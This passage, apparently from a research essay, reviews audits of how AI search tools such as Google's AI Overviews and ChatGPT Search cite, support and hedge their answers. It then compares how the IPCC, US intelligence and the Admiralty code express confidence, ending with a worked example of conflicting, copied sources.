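The audit did not check whether the claims were true, so it would label an accurate copy of a false page "clear" and a true fact from the model's memory "omitted". It is therefore misleading for the summary by WashU, the researchers' university, to call the 11% an "error rate". The 11% is a share of claims, not of results as Popular Science describes it. Overviews contained 13 claims on average, and 58% had at least one unsupported claim.

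### Why credible sources didn't guarantee support

Xu and colleagues found that source quality and support were largely unrelated. Overviews about health cited pages with an average quality score of 0.737, slightly below the 0.748 for sport. Yet 94.8% of the health claims were supported, while the figure for sport was close to the overall average of 89%. The health result comes from only 74 overviews. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy. Xu and colleagues cite it for inconsistencies between overviews and their sources.

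The lack of a relation makes sense because a site's score depends on what its journalists publish, whereas an unsupported claim arises when the model turns several pages into a paragraph. In the Artemis II example, the overview got the route wrong even though the page was right.

Suppose the sources for a hypothetical AI overview support 89% of its claims, 98% of the supported claims are true, and half of the unsupported ones are true. Then 0.89 × 0.98 + 0.11 × 0.50 = 92.7% of all its claims are true. Perfectly reliable sources would raise this only to 94.5%, while ensuring that the existing sources support every claim would raise it to 98%.

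The ambiguous label is the audit's only direct measure of conflict between sources. For example, one overview described *Good Grief* as Dan Levy's 2024 directing debut, although one cited page dated the film to 2023 and another to 2024. The audit labeled 1,367 claims ambiguous, so at most 18% of the overviews contained one. The label doesn't show whether the overview mentioned the disagreement.

Xu and colleagues counted pages and sites without grouping those that shared an origin, so the audit doesn't show how many independent sources a typical overview's eight citations represent.

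### Correct answers with unsupported claims

The *New York Times* commissioned Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, to test the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews. Oumi ran SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of just over 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers, through Google in late 2025 and again in early 2026. One language model judged whether each overview answered the question correctly, and another judged whether the sources supported each claim.

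In the 2026 run, about 91% of the overviews contained the correct answer. Only 39% of all overviews were both correct and fully supported, while 52% were correct but contained at least one claim that the sources didn't support. The unsupported claim was not necessarily the answer, because Oumi checked only the answer for accuracy but checked every claim for support. For example, an overview that correctly names a scientist but adds the wrong birthplace counts as accurate but not fully supported.

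Oumi estimated that 67% of claims were supported, compared with 89% in the larger audit by Xu and colleagues. Oumi's questions were harder, and it checked only the passages that Google's links pointed to, along with each page's title and address, while Xu and colleagues read whole pages. If the supporting sentence was elsewhere on the page, Oumi would have counted the claim as unsupported.

The AI news site The Decoder reported that when Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3, accuracy rose, but the share of correct answers not fully supported by the linked pages also rose, from 37% to 56%. The newer model may add more detail from memory, which could make its answers more accurate but the linked pages a poorer guide to how far to trust them.

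Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said that the study "has serious holes" and doesn't reflect what people search for, according to Slashdot's *Testing Suggests Google's AI Overviews Tells Millions of Lies Per Hour* (2026). Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, a smaller question set whose answers its researchers have checked. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about 3% of each other. Mistakes in the answer key would affect the 91% but not the 67%, because judging support doesn't require the key. The complaint that the questions don't reflect real searches could apply to both figures. Oumi's hand checks were small, with one sample covering just 25 accurate overviews.

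Google's AI overviews can contradict the sources shown with them. The newspaper's article, republished as The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), describes a man who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The overview answered that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a news story about it. In another case, an overview denied that the Classical Music Hall of Fame existed while citing the organisation's own website, which listed the induction of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma. An answer can also be false even when a source supports it. TechSpot, a technology site, reports that a BBC journalist published a deliberately false blog post and that Google was repeating it a day later.

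### How wrong answers were phrased

None of these figures measures how confident the answers sounded. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, examined this in February 2025 by testing eight tools: ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Grok 2, Grok 3 and Gemini. Columbia Journalism Review published the results in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The companies have since updated these products, so the results describe earlier versions.

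The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave every tool an excerpt from each article, making 1,600 queries. Each query asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Pasting any of the excerpts into an ordinary Google search brought up the original among the first three results, but the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%.

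Most tools rarely used phrases such as "it appears" or "might", or reported that they couldn't find the article. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, but it signalled doubt in only 15 responses and never declined to answer. At least 119 of its wrong answers therefore came with no sign of doubt, and at most 36% of its unhedged answers were right.

One can treat this wording as a confidence score with two levels, doubtful and sure. In the best case, with all 15 hedges on the 134 wrong answers, ChatGPT's AUROC would be 15/134 + ½ × 119/134, or about 0.56, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. This result applies only to ChatGPT's wording, because the model may have assigned lower probabilities to its wrong answers without expressing that doubt in the text.

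The paid tools gave more correct answers than the free versions, and also more wrong ones. They could do both because they declined fewer queries. Suppose a free tool gets 80 of 200 queries right, gets 60 wrong and declines 60, while the paid version gets 90 right, gets 100 wrong and declines 10. A user who acts on the paid tool's answers will be wrong 53% of the time, compared with 43% for the free tool. Copilot declined most often, and declined more queries than it answered.

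The test also showed that citing republished copies can obscure the original source. Perplexity Pro cited republished versions for three of the ten *Texas Tribune* excerpts, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the newspaper. ChatGPT cited a *USA Today* article through Yahoo News. A system that rates sources by web address would give that article Yahoo's rating, and if it found both versions, it might count them as two sources.

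The researchers acknowledge that few people use search tools to identify excerpts, and that they ran each query only once. Some publishers had also blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. The blocking might explain why a tool couldn't find an article, but not why it confidently named the wrong one.

### Agreement made on purpose

Propaganda networks produce duplicates deliberately, unlike the accidental duplication in Yahoo's copy of a newspaper article. NPR's *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* reports that networks of pro-Kremlin outlets were already publishing in bulk before AI chatbots became popular, and that at least one such site has published more since propagandists began using AI to write articles.

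A system that counts each of these sites as an independent source will be far too confident, as with any copied claim. Machine-written text makes this mistake more likely because each page can word the claim differently. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for studying how a search product's citations relate to whether people or machines wrote the pages.

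In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested how often such material reaches users. They wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. In one, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled. All the chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected the premise.

On average, the chatbots debunked the false narrative about three-quarters of the time. The AI summaries in Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo did so less often, but still in a majority of cases overall. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, DuckDuckGo's debunked a smaller share, and Bing's debunked fewer than half. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its result comes from fewer than 15 cases. Even the chatbots' average has a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way.

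NPR also compared the AI tools with ordinary search results. It failed an AI answer that didn't challenge the narrative at all, and a page of search results whose relevant links offered only false information. By these standards, chatbots failed less often than search engines, and AI summaries failed more often. The comparison favors the search engines, since a single accurate link was enough to pass even if most users would never open it.

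Google disagreed with the method. It argued that many of the failed responses gave useful context and links, and that such queries are rare. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Microsoft said that it encourages users to review the sources, and its search engine no longer produces summaries for the failed queries that NPR shared with it.

### Planted pages or missing ones

Researchers disagree about why AI tools repeat such claims. Some think propagandists publish so many pages that they displace or outnumber accurate ones in search results. Others mainly blame data voids, which are subjects with so few good pages that a search finds the false ones by default. These two causes call for different ways of setting confidence. When false claims have crowded out accurate reports, the system needs to detect that the pages share an origin. It needs to detect how little evidence it has, and abstain,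 when there are no accurate reports to find.

NPR's results don't settle the question, but they suggest that neither account is complete. The AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the ordinary search links did, so the AI tools don't seem to have been especially likely to cite planted pages. Yet the summaries failed more often than the links. In some of those cases, the summary left the claim unchallenged even though the first page of results probably included an accurate link, which a lack of good pages can't explain.

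Some voids exist in only one language. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that an AI tool had found and summarised for him the only existing rebuttal of some conspiracy theories, which was in Turkish. But sources in another language can also bias answers. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute this to the government's control of the media. NPR and NewsGuard asked their questions only in English.

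The BBC journalist's blog post fits both accounts. The journalist planted it, and it may have worked because no other page covered the subject. To separate the two causes, researchers could take each false narrative a tool repeats, add an accurate page to the material it searches, and see whether the answer changes. With a commercial product, outsiders would have to publish the page and wait for the search engine to find it.

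In at least one answer in the NPR test, ChatGPT traced several reports to a common origin, as a model must do to avoid treating copied reports as independent evidence. When asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, it pointed out that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. NPR doesn't report how often the tools identified a common origin.

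### What developers disclose about source selection

The companies that run these products publish general principles. In its document on AI Overviews, Google describes a custom Gemini model that works with its ranking systems and database of facts, and claims that the overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might". Google shows an overview when it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses" and when the overview adds something to ordinary search. As Xu and colleagues point out, it doesn't publish the criteria or thresholds for that decision.

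According to NPR, OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, instructs them to "focus on evidence-based information from reliable sources". The instruction does not define reliability or include a rule for combining sources that disagree. Popular Science reports that OpenAI encourages people to check citations and rely on authoritative sources for important questions. The magazine also cites a March 2026 study in which 71.4% of the sources quoted by GPT-5 counted as reliable in a media fact-checking database.

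Perplexity's statements in the Columbia Journalism Review article concern access and payment. The company says it respects publishers' instructions to crawlers, although the Tow Center found signs that it hadn't always done so. It also shares revenue with some publishers. Neither policy determines how much weight a publisher's claim gets when another source contradicts it.

Popular Science concludes that AI companies don't fully explain how their tools judge which sources are reliable and relevant. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity don't appear to publish the weights their search products give to different sources, or any test of whether those weights match the sources' accuracy. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published formula would help people push their own pages into the answers, but companies could publish how often their answers are right at each level of confidence without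 creating that problem.

### What an outside audit can't measure

An auditor can see which pages a product cites, but not which pages the model received. Oumi assumed that Gemini received the highlighted passages, titles and URLs, but acknowledges that Gemini may also have used other parts of the pages, or sources that Google doesn't show. A claim may therefore have had support in a document that readers can't see. A model could also answer from memory and cite a page that happens to agree.

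The cited pages also change between searches. In the AI Overviews audit, Xu and colleagues compared 17,867 pairs of searches for the same query, using queries that trended on more than one day. In 96% of pairs, an overview appeared both times or neither time. But when one appeared both times, the two cited exactly the same set of pages in only 0.24% of cases. On average, about 16% of the pages cited by either overview were cited by both. For two overviews with eight citations each, that is about two pages in common. Some of this turnover is expected because news moves quickly, but an audit of one overview still covers little of the evidence behind a later one for the same query.

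The largest gap in the audits is that they do not measure the products' internal confidence. They assess whether answers are true or supported, but measuring calibration also requires a probability for each answer, and the products give users only prose. A system that assigns an answer a 55% probability can write the same sentence as one that assigns it 99%. The Tow Center's count of hedges measured the confidence expressed to users, which could be higher or lower than the model's estimate.

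Users can't infer much from a missing overview either. Google's "high confidence" rule is a form of abstention, so a missing overview may mean that the system had doubts, but Google also withholds overviews on sensitive subjects and where it thinks they would add nothing. Across the 19 subject categories, Xu and colleagues found no significant relation between how often overviews appeared and how many of their claims had support. Users also can't tell from the overviews they see whether the threshold for "high confidence" is, say, 60% or 95%.

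## How to tell users how sure an answer is

A search assistant that calculates a 74% chance that its answer is true still has to tell the user how sure it is. Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have had the same task for decades, because they combine conflicting evidence for readers who can't check it. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) distinguish between using precise values ("there is a 0.5 chance"), ranges, and phrases such as "not very likely" to express probability.

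### Evidence and agreement in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments. Its authors follow rules in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

For each finding, the authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They grade agreement separately as low, medium or high. They combine the two grades into one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". Confidence rises with both grades, but the guidance has no formula, so two teams could assign different levels to the same pair of grades. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, the authors report only the two grades.

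Grading evidence and agreement separately helps with copied reports. Eight web pages that repeat one press release have high agreement but limited evidence, since evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines point the same way. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. To keep judgments independent, they suggest that each author write down an assessment before the discussion starts.

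Unlike confidence as defined earlier, the panel's "confidence" is a judgement about the evidence, not a probability. Probabilities have their own scale of phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". Authors normally use this scale only when their confidence in the finding is high or very high. They must not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. A search assistant that reported 50% because it had found nothing useful would break that rule.

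In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed 346 experts who were contributing to IPCC reports, though many skipped questions. The experts assigned more confidence when evidence was stronger and when agreement was higher, but evidence had the larger effect. Agreement also mattered more when the evidence was robust, which makes sense because agreement adds little if everyone relies on the same weak evidence. When evidence was robust but agreement was low, 14% declined to assign any confidence level, compared with 3% when both were high.

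However, the experts didn't keep the two scales separate. They gave wider probability ranges for a phrase such as "likely" when it came with medium confidence than with high confidence, although the guidance gives each phrase one fixed range. Kause and colleagues also cite interviews in which some of the panel's authors treated confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others saw confidence as a judgement of how good the likelihood estimate was. Users of a search assistant, who have no training in either scale, would probably disagree at least as much.

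### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

US intelligence agencies follow ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive known as ICD 203 from the office that oversees them. It separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement. Analysts must express likelihood with one of seven terms, or with a matching set of synonyms such as "probable" for "likely". The table compares them with the closest terms on the IPCC's scale:

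| ICD 203 term | Range | Closest IPCC term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

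An answer with a 60% chance of being true is "likely" on the intelligence scale and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's climate scale. The IPCC's ranges also overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". A search assistant that used either set of words without the numbers would leave readers guessing which scale it meant.

An analyst's confidence can depend on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic of the argument and the analyst's knowledge of the topic. To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. It also requires them to describe their sources, including factors such as age, access, motivation and possible deception, and strongly encourages them to summarise which sources matter most to the main judgements. Such a summary would suit a search assistant well because it gives the reader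 a reason for the stated likelihood.

The US National Intelligence University (NIU, 2024) argues that confidence levels have not worked well in practice. In a paper that draws on information up to April 2019, it attributes this to the directive's original 2007 version, which left the levels undefined. Agencies then disagreed about the criteria, and sentences that mixed likelihood with confidence confused senior readers. The 2015 rule against mixing them did not end the confusion, and analysts seem to choose "moderate" for most products.

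According to NIU, the same factors determine both the probability of a claim and an analyst's confidence in it. An analyst can't sensibly write that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow and then express low confidence in that statement. Similarly, if a retrieval-augmented model's probability already allows for poor sources, a separate warning about them may lead the reader to discount the answer twice.

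Intelligence agencies have also tried numbers. According to a CIA article, the Defense Intelligence Agency began an experiment in January 1976 that put percentages in two of its main product lines. NIU reports that the trial also used letters to show the analyst's confidence in the source material. The agency ended the experiment, although some later products still expressed judgements as percentages or chances out of ten.

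### Grading the source and the claim

The Admiralty code, also called the NATO system, gives a letter to the source and a number to the information. *Admiralty Scale*, a machine-readable version of the code, lists these grades:

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: Completely reliable | 1: Confirmed by other sources |
| B: Usually reliable | 2: Probably true |
| C: Fairly reliable | 3: Possibly true |
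| D: Not usually reliable | 4: Doubtful |
| E: Unreliable | 5: Improbable |
| F: Reliability cannot be judged | 6: Truth cannot be judged |

The code grades an improbable claim from a usually reliable newspaper B5, with B for the newspaper and 5 for the claim. A reader can therefore doubt the claim without lowering the newspaper's grade, which a single site-wide rating doesn't allow. NATO's definition of grade 1 also requires certainty that the new information comes from a different source than the information already held, so seven copies of a story shouldn't raise it to grade 1.

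The letters are easy to misread as school grades. F comes after E, but it means that nobody has a basis for judging the source. A user who made this mistake would trust a new website less than one with a record of false claims.

The words also lack fixed probabilities. A military data standard with nearly identical grades defines "not usually reliable" (grade D) as accurate less than 70% of the time. A source that is right 65% of the time would get this grade. Its report multiplies the odds of its answer by only 1.9 on a yes-or-no question, but by 18.6 when there are ten possible wrong answers. A reader who dismissed every D source would sometimes discard strong evidence.

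### How readers interpret the words

Fixed terms only work if readers understand them roughly as intended. In a study covering 24 countries, members of the public read sentences from IPCC reports, including one that said heat waves will "very likely" become more frequent. Fordham University reports that the vast majority took this to mean a probability of around 70%, whereas the panel means more than 90%. Adding numbers to the words helped considerably, and for the most extreme terms it doubled the share of interpretations that matched the panel's guidelines.

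In 2019, *Verbal probabilities*, by Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, tested ICD 203's terms on 924 people, just over half of them Australian. Each person read eight statements from US intelligence reports and, for each one, gave the lowest and highest probabilities the writer might have meant, along with a best estimate. The researchers compared each person's range with the official one by dividing the width the two ranges share by the total width they cover. For example, if a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover, an overlap of 53%.

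| How readers could see the official ranges | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| By clicking a link to a table | 39% | 64% |
| By hovering over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people with a link opened it, and those who opened it used it for only about two of the eight statements. Fewer than half reported using the hover feature, even though the instructions pointed it out. If a search assistant put its confidence or source ratings behind an icon, few users would probably see them.

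Numbers in brackets worked much better, but readers could do well by copying the range in front of them. The test measured whether they understood what the author meant, not whether they made better decisions or whether the author's probability was right.

The choice of phrase can also affect decisions when the probability is the same. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when told there was "some possibility" that it would work as when told its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A separate group gave both phrases the same numerical probability. In Wintle and colleagues' own experiment, interpretations of "unlikely" and "very unlikely" varied more than those of "likely" and "very likely".

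Everyday hedges can be even vaguer. In a survey published by the CIA, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers mostly agreed on the meaning of "likely" and "probable", but not on "possible", "might" or "we believe". The policy officers consistently assigned lower probabilities than the analysts. The Tow Center counted "might" among the phrases that signal doubt in AI answers, but readers may disagree about how much doubt such phrases express.

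### What people infer from AI answers

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, compared language models' internal confidence with people's confidence after they read the models' answers and explanations. People overestimated how often the answers were right, and their confidence was a worse guide to which answers were right than the models' internal confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

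Steyvers and colleagues then reworded the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence, and both gaps narrowed. Part of the problem was therefore the wording, which a developer can fix without making the model more accurate. But the fix depends on the internal confidence being informative, and in the tests described earlier, it often wasn't when retrieved documents conflicted.

In an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in the engine, agreed with it less often, and gave more accurate answers themselves. An exploratory analysis suggested that they relied less on the engine's wrong answers, although they still followed some of them.

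The impersonal version, such as "It's not clear, but...", had similar but weaker effects, which weren't statistically significant. Impersonal wording may still help, but the evidence for the first-person version is better. Readers can't tell from either version whether the doubt comes from a poor source, a conflict between good sources or a lack of documents.

Hedges also need to appear on the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose 70 of a system's 100 answers are correct, and readers reject 30% of hedged answers. If the system hedges every answer, readers reject 21 correct answers and 9 wrong ones. If it hedges only 10 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones, readers reject 3 correct answers and 6 wrong ones. With selective hedging, readers reject far fewer correct answers and still reject most of the wrong ones they would have rejected if every answer were hedged.

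Citations are another signal that readers may overvalue. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. The audits of deployed products found unsupported claims next to visible links, so a link alone is a poor guide to confidence.

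There is less evidence on whether it helps to show readers the quality of the sources or the disagreement between them. *Trusting Sources and Machines* (2026), a project published by the Laboratory of Analytic Sciences, explores how retrieval-augmented systems could convey uncertainty both about the documents' origin and reliability and about the model's synthesis of them. This division is close to ICD 203's, so the project's designers would need to test for the confusion that intelligence readers experienced.

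### Matching hedges to a calibrated score

Choosing words by how people understand them can reduce misreading. Wintle and colleagues asked 809 people which probability best matched each of ICD 203's seven terms, shown without surrounding text. They set the boundary between neighbouring terms at the probability that people were equally likely to match with either. The resulting ranges were fairly close to the official ones. Ho and colleagues had earlier used the same approach with a small group of intelligence analysts, whose understanding of the terms differed from the official definitions.

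In May 2026, Yeh, Dong and colleagues automated the idea in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*. Their method, RALC, rewrites a finished answer so that it sounds as confident as it should. Despite its name, it retrieves hedging phrases instead of documents.

RALC needs a list of hedges, each with a confidence score. Language models supplied the phrases, from "my random guess is" to "without a doubt". Another model put each phrase into 20 sentences that nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home". Three small language models then each rated every sentence three times for how confident it sounded, which gave up to 180 ratings per phrase. RALC stores the ratings as a distribution because two phrases can have the same average rating but differ in how much readers agree about them.

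The system also needs a confidence score for the answer. The most successful version samples 20 answers and uses the share with the most common meaning. RALC corrects this score with Platt scaling, a calibration map with two adjustable numbers:

μ′ = σ(w · logit(μ) + b)

Here μ is the original confidence, logit(μ) is the logarithm of its odds, and σ turns the result back into a probability. The developer chooses w and b using questions with known answers. For example, if w is 0.5 and b is −0.3, a confidence of 90% becomes 69%. RALC then shortlists 30 phrases whose average rating is near 69%, picks the five whose distributions match best, and has a language model rewrite the answer using them as a guide.

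Yeh and colleagues tested this on five open models and three sets of questions. They used 30% of each set to fit the correction and the rest to test it. The table gives average results for the version based on sampled answers. The AUROC figures are for the confidence that the wording conveys:

| Questions | Fall in calibration error | AUROC, original wording | AUROC, prompt to hedge | AUROC, RALC |
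|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 59% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 45% | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

RALC did better than telling the model to express any uncertainty. With Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD 2.0, for example, the instruction reduced the calibration error only from 0.305 to 0.302, while RALC reduced it to 0.122. The AUROC figures are still modest, so even readers who perceived the hedges exactly as intended would often find that a wrong answer sounded as confident as a right one.

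These results come from simulated readers. The three models that scored the phrases also judged the rewritten answers, so any misreading they share would affect both steps. Their ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.85 on a separate test, but the experiment didn't measure whether people who read the rewritten answers relied on them more sensibly.

Yeh and colleagues also introduced a score called faithfulness divergence, which measures how surprised readers should be when they learn whether an answer was right. A false answer scores higher when readers agree that it sounds confident. In one comparison, such answers scored 2.93, and false answers whose confidence readers disagreed about scored 0.49, although the second group also sounded less confident on average. A system could therefore reduce its penalty for errors by writing vaguely. The researchers advise using the score alongside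 calibration measures and not as a target by itself.

RALC can only convey the confidence it is given, and agreement among sampled answers doesn't show whether the retrieved pages were copied from one another. The correction would help only if the labelled questions included copied mistakes, and even then it would lower confidence just as much for answers supported by eight independent sources.

### One answer in six formats

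Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the search returns nine pages. One is a newspaper story that gives 1912, and seven others that copied it also give 1912. The ninth, from the county archive, gives 1915. The newspaper is right on 70% of such questions and the archive on 90%. Their errors are independent, and there are ten possible wrong years.

By Bayes' rule, the newspaper contributes a factor of 23.3 to 1912 and the archive a factor of 90 to 1915. Each of the other nine years has a factor of 1. The probability of 1915 is therefore 90/(90 + 23.3 + 9), or 74%, and the probability of 1912 is 19%. If all eight pages had been independent, the odds would have been nearly a billion to one in favor of 1912.

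"Eight sources agree" would be accurate, because eight sites give the same year, but it would mislead nearly everyone. The seven sites that copied the newspaper add no evidence, so even without the archive's page, the eight sites would justify only 70% confidence in 1912. 1915 can be the more likely year even if the system isn't certain about the copying. With a prior probability of only 10% that the seven copied the newspaper, and all eight independent otherwise, 1915 would still be 64% likely.

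The system could present this evidence in several ways:

| Format | What the user reads | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "1915 (74%)." | The reason, and the rival answer |
| Hedge | "Probably 1915." | An exact probability, the reason and the rival answer |
| Source count | "1912, according to eight of nine sources." | The common origin and the archive's better record |
| Quality and agreement | "1915. One good source, low agreement." | A probability and the rival answer |
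| Both answers | "The county archive gives 1915. A newspaper story that seven other sites repeat gives 1912." | Which answer is more likely |
| Abstention | "The sources conflict, so the year is uncertain." | Both years and their backers |

The hedge "likely" works well here if readers understand it as intended. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, people's best estimate for the word averaged 73%, which is almost exactly right for this answer. But they report that readers in an earlier study of IPCC sentences put it at 54%, so the same word could convey moderate confidence in one setting and almost none in another.

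A source count does the most harm, because it makes the less likely year look nearly certain. Counting origins instead of sites would be better, but with one origin on each side, it would suggest a tie, so it would still have to include information about reliability.

A statement of evidence quality and agreement can mislead users if the system counts agreement by page. If eight of nine pages agree because they copy the same source, agreement looks high even though the only two independent sources disagree. A developer who adopted the IPCC's grid would therefore have to group copies before grading agreement.

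Showing both answers lets users apply what they know. A local historian might recognise that the archive's date is for the official ceremony and the newspaper's is for the first traffic, in which case both years could be right. But two answers shown with equal prominence may look equally likely, although one is nearly four times as likely as the other. Showing both also leaves a hurried user with more work.

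Whether to abstain depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. The answer 1915 has a 74% chance of being right, so it is worth giving unless a wrong answer would do more than about 2.8 times as much harm as a right answer would do good. Giving it is probably fine for a pub quiz, but not for a bronze plaque. Someone ordering a plaque would still be better off knowing that the archive and the newspaper disagree than being told nothing.

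Researchers have tested only some of these formats on readers. Experiments support putting numerical ranges beside verbal probabilities, expressing doubt in the first person, and matching explanations to the model's confidence. The experiments on citations support a warning more than a recommendation. Experts have long used the two-part statement, but the evidence that ordinary readers understand it is much weaker. The case for showing both answers with the sources that support each rests mainly on what the reader needs to know. None of the reader experiments described here tested a conflict in which most of the pages had copied one source.

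### The case for a single number

A percentage is the easiest format to act on. The calculation about the plaque needs a probability, and a user who reads only "probably" has to make one up. Percentages also let anyone check the system by collecting the answers it gave at 70% and seeing whether about 70% of them were right. Words like "probably" can be checked this way only if the developer publishes the range of probabilities each one stands for.

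People may object to numbers less once they are used to them. Wintle and colleagues describe an eight-year trial in which a Canadian intelligence unit put chances out of ten beside verbal judgements. Analysts resisted at first because the figures might look like scientific measurements. Alan Barnes reported that they got used to the practice and that it drew more attention to the judgements themselves. He was assessing his own initiative, so his report is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

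The main argument against a single number is that it can look more precise than its inputs. The 74% for the bridge depends on the archive being right 90% of the time. If the true figure is 80%, the probability of 1915 is 55%, and if it is 95%, the probability is 85%. Few systems can estimate a source's reliability on a specific subject well enough to choose between 80%, 90% and 95%.

A confidence percentage also doesn't show how easily new evidence could change it. Suppose a system reports 70% confidence in a yes-or-no answer because its only source has been right on 7 of 10 checked claims. If three more checks all find errors, the record becomes 7 out of 13, and confidence should drop to 54%. If the original record was 700 out of 1,000, the same three errors would lower confidence only to 69.8%. A user with time to investigate therefore has more reason to check the source's record when it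 is short.

When the user must decide immediately, a single probability is enough. It should already include uncertainty about source reliability, and answers with the same probability justify the same choice. Extra information about reliability matters when the user can wait, look for another source or correct a mistake in the system's assumptions.

These arguments support giving a rounded probability with a short explanation of the evidence. For the bridge, a system could write: "Probably 1915 (about 55–85%), according to the county archive. Eight sites give 1912, but they seem to repeat one newspaper story." The probability range comes right after the answer, where readers will see it.

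Even this version could fail if readers treat the second sentence as a reason to lower the stated range further. That risk is realistic, since the IPCC's own experts widened their ranges when they saw a lower confidence level. Researchers could test for it by showing the same answers to different groups, each in a different format, and asking readers for the probability that each answer is true. The explanation would be harmful if readers who saw it with the percentage gave less accurate probabilities than readers who saw the percentage alone. The test would need to include conflicts with copied sources and conflicts with independent ones, because a format that makes readers doubt every majority would help them when sources are copied but mislead them when sources are independent.
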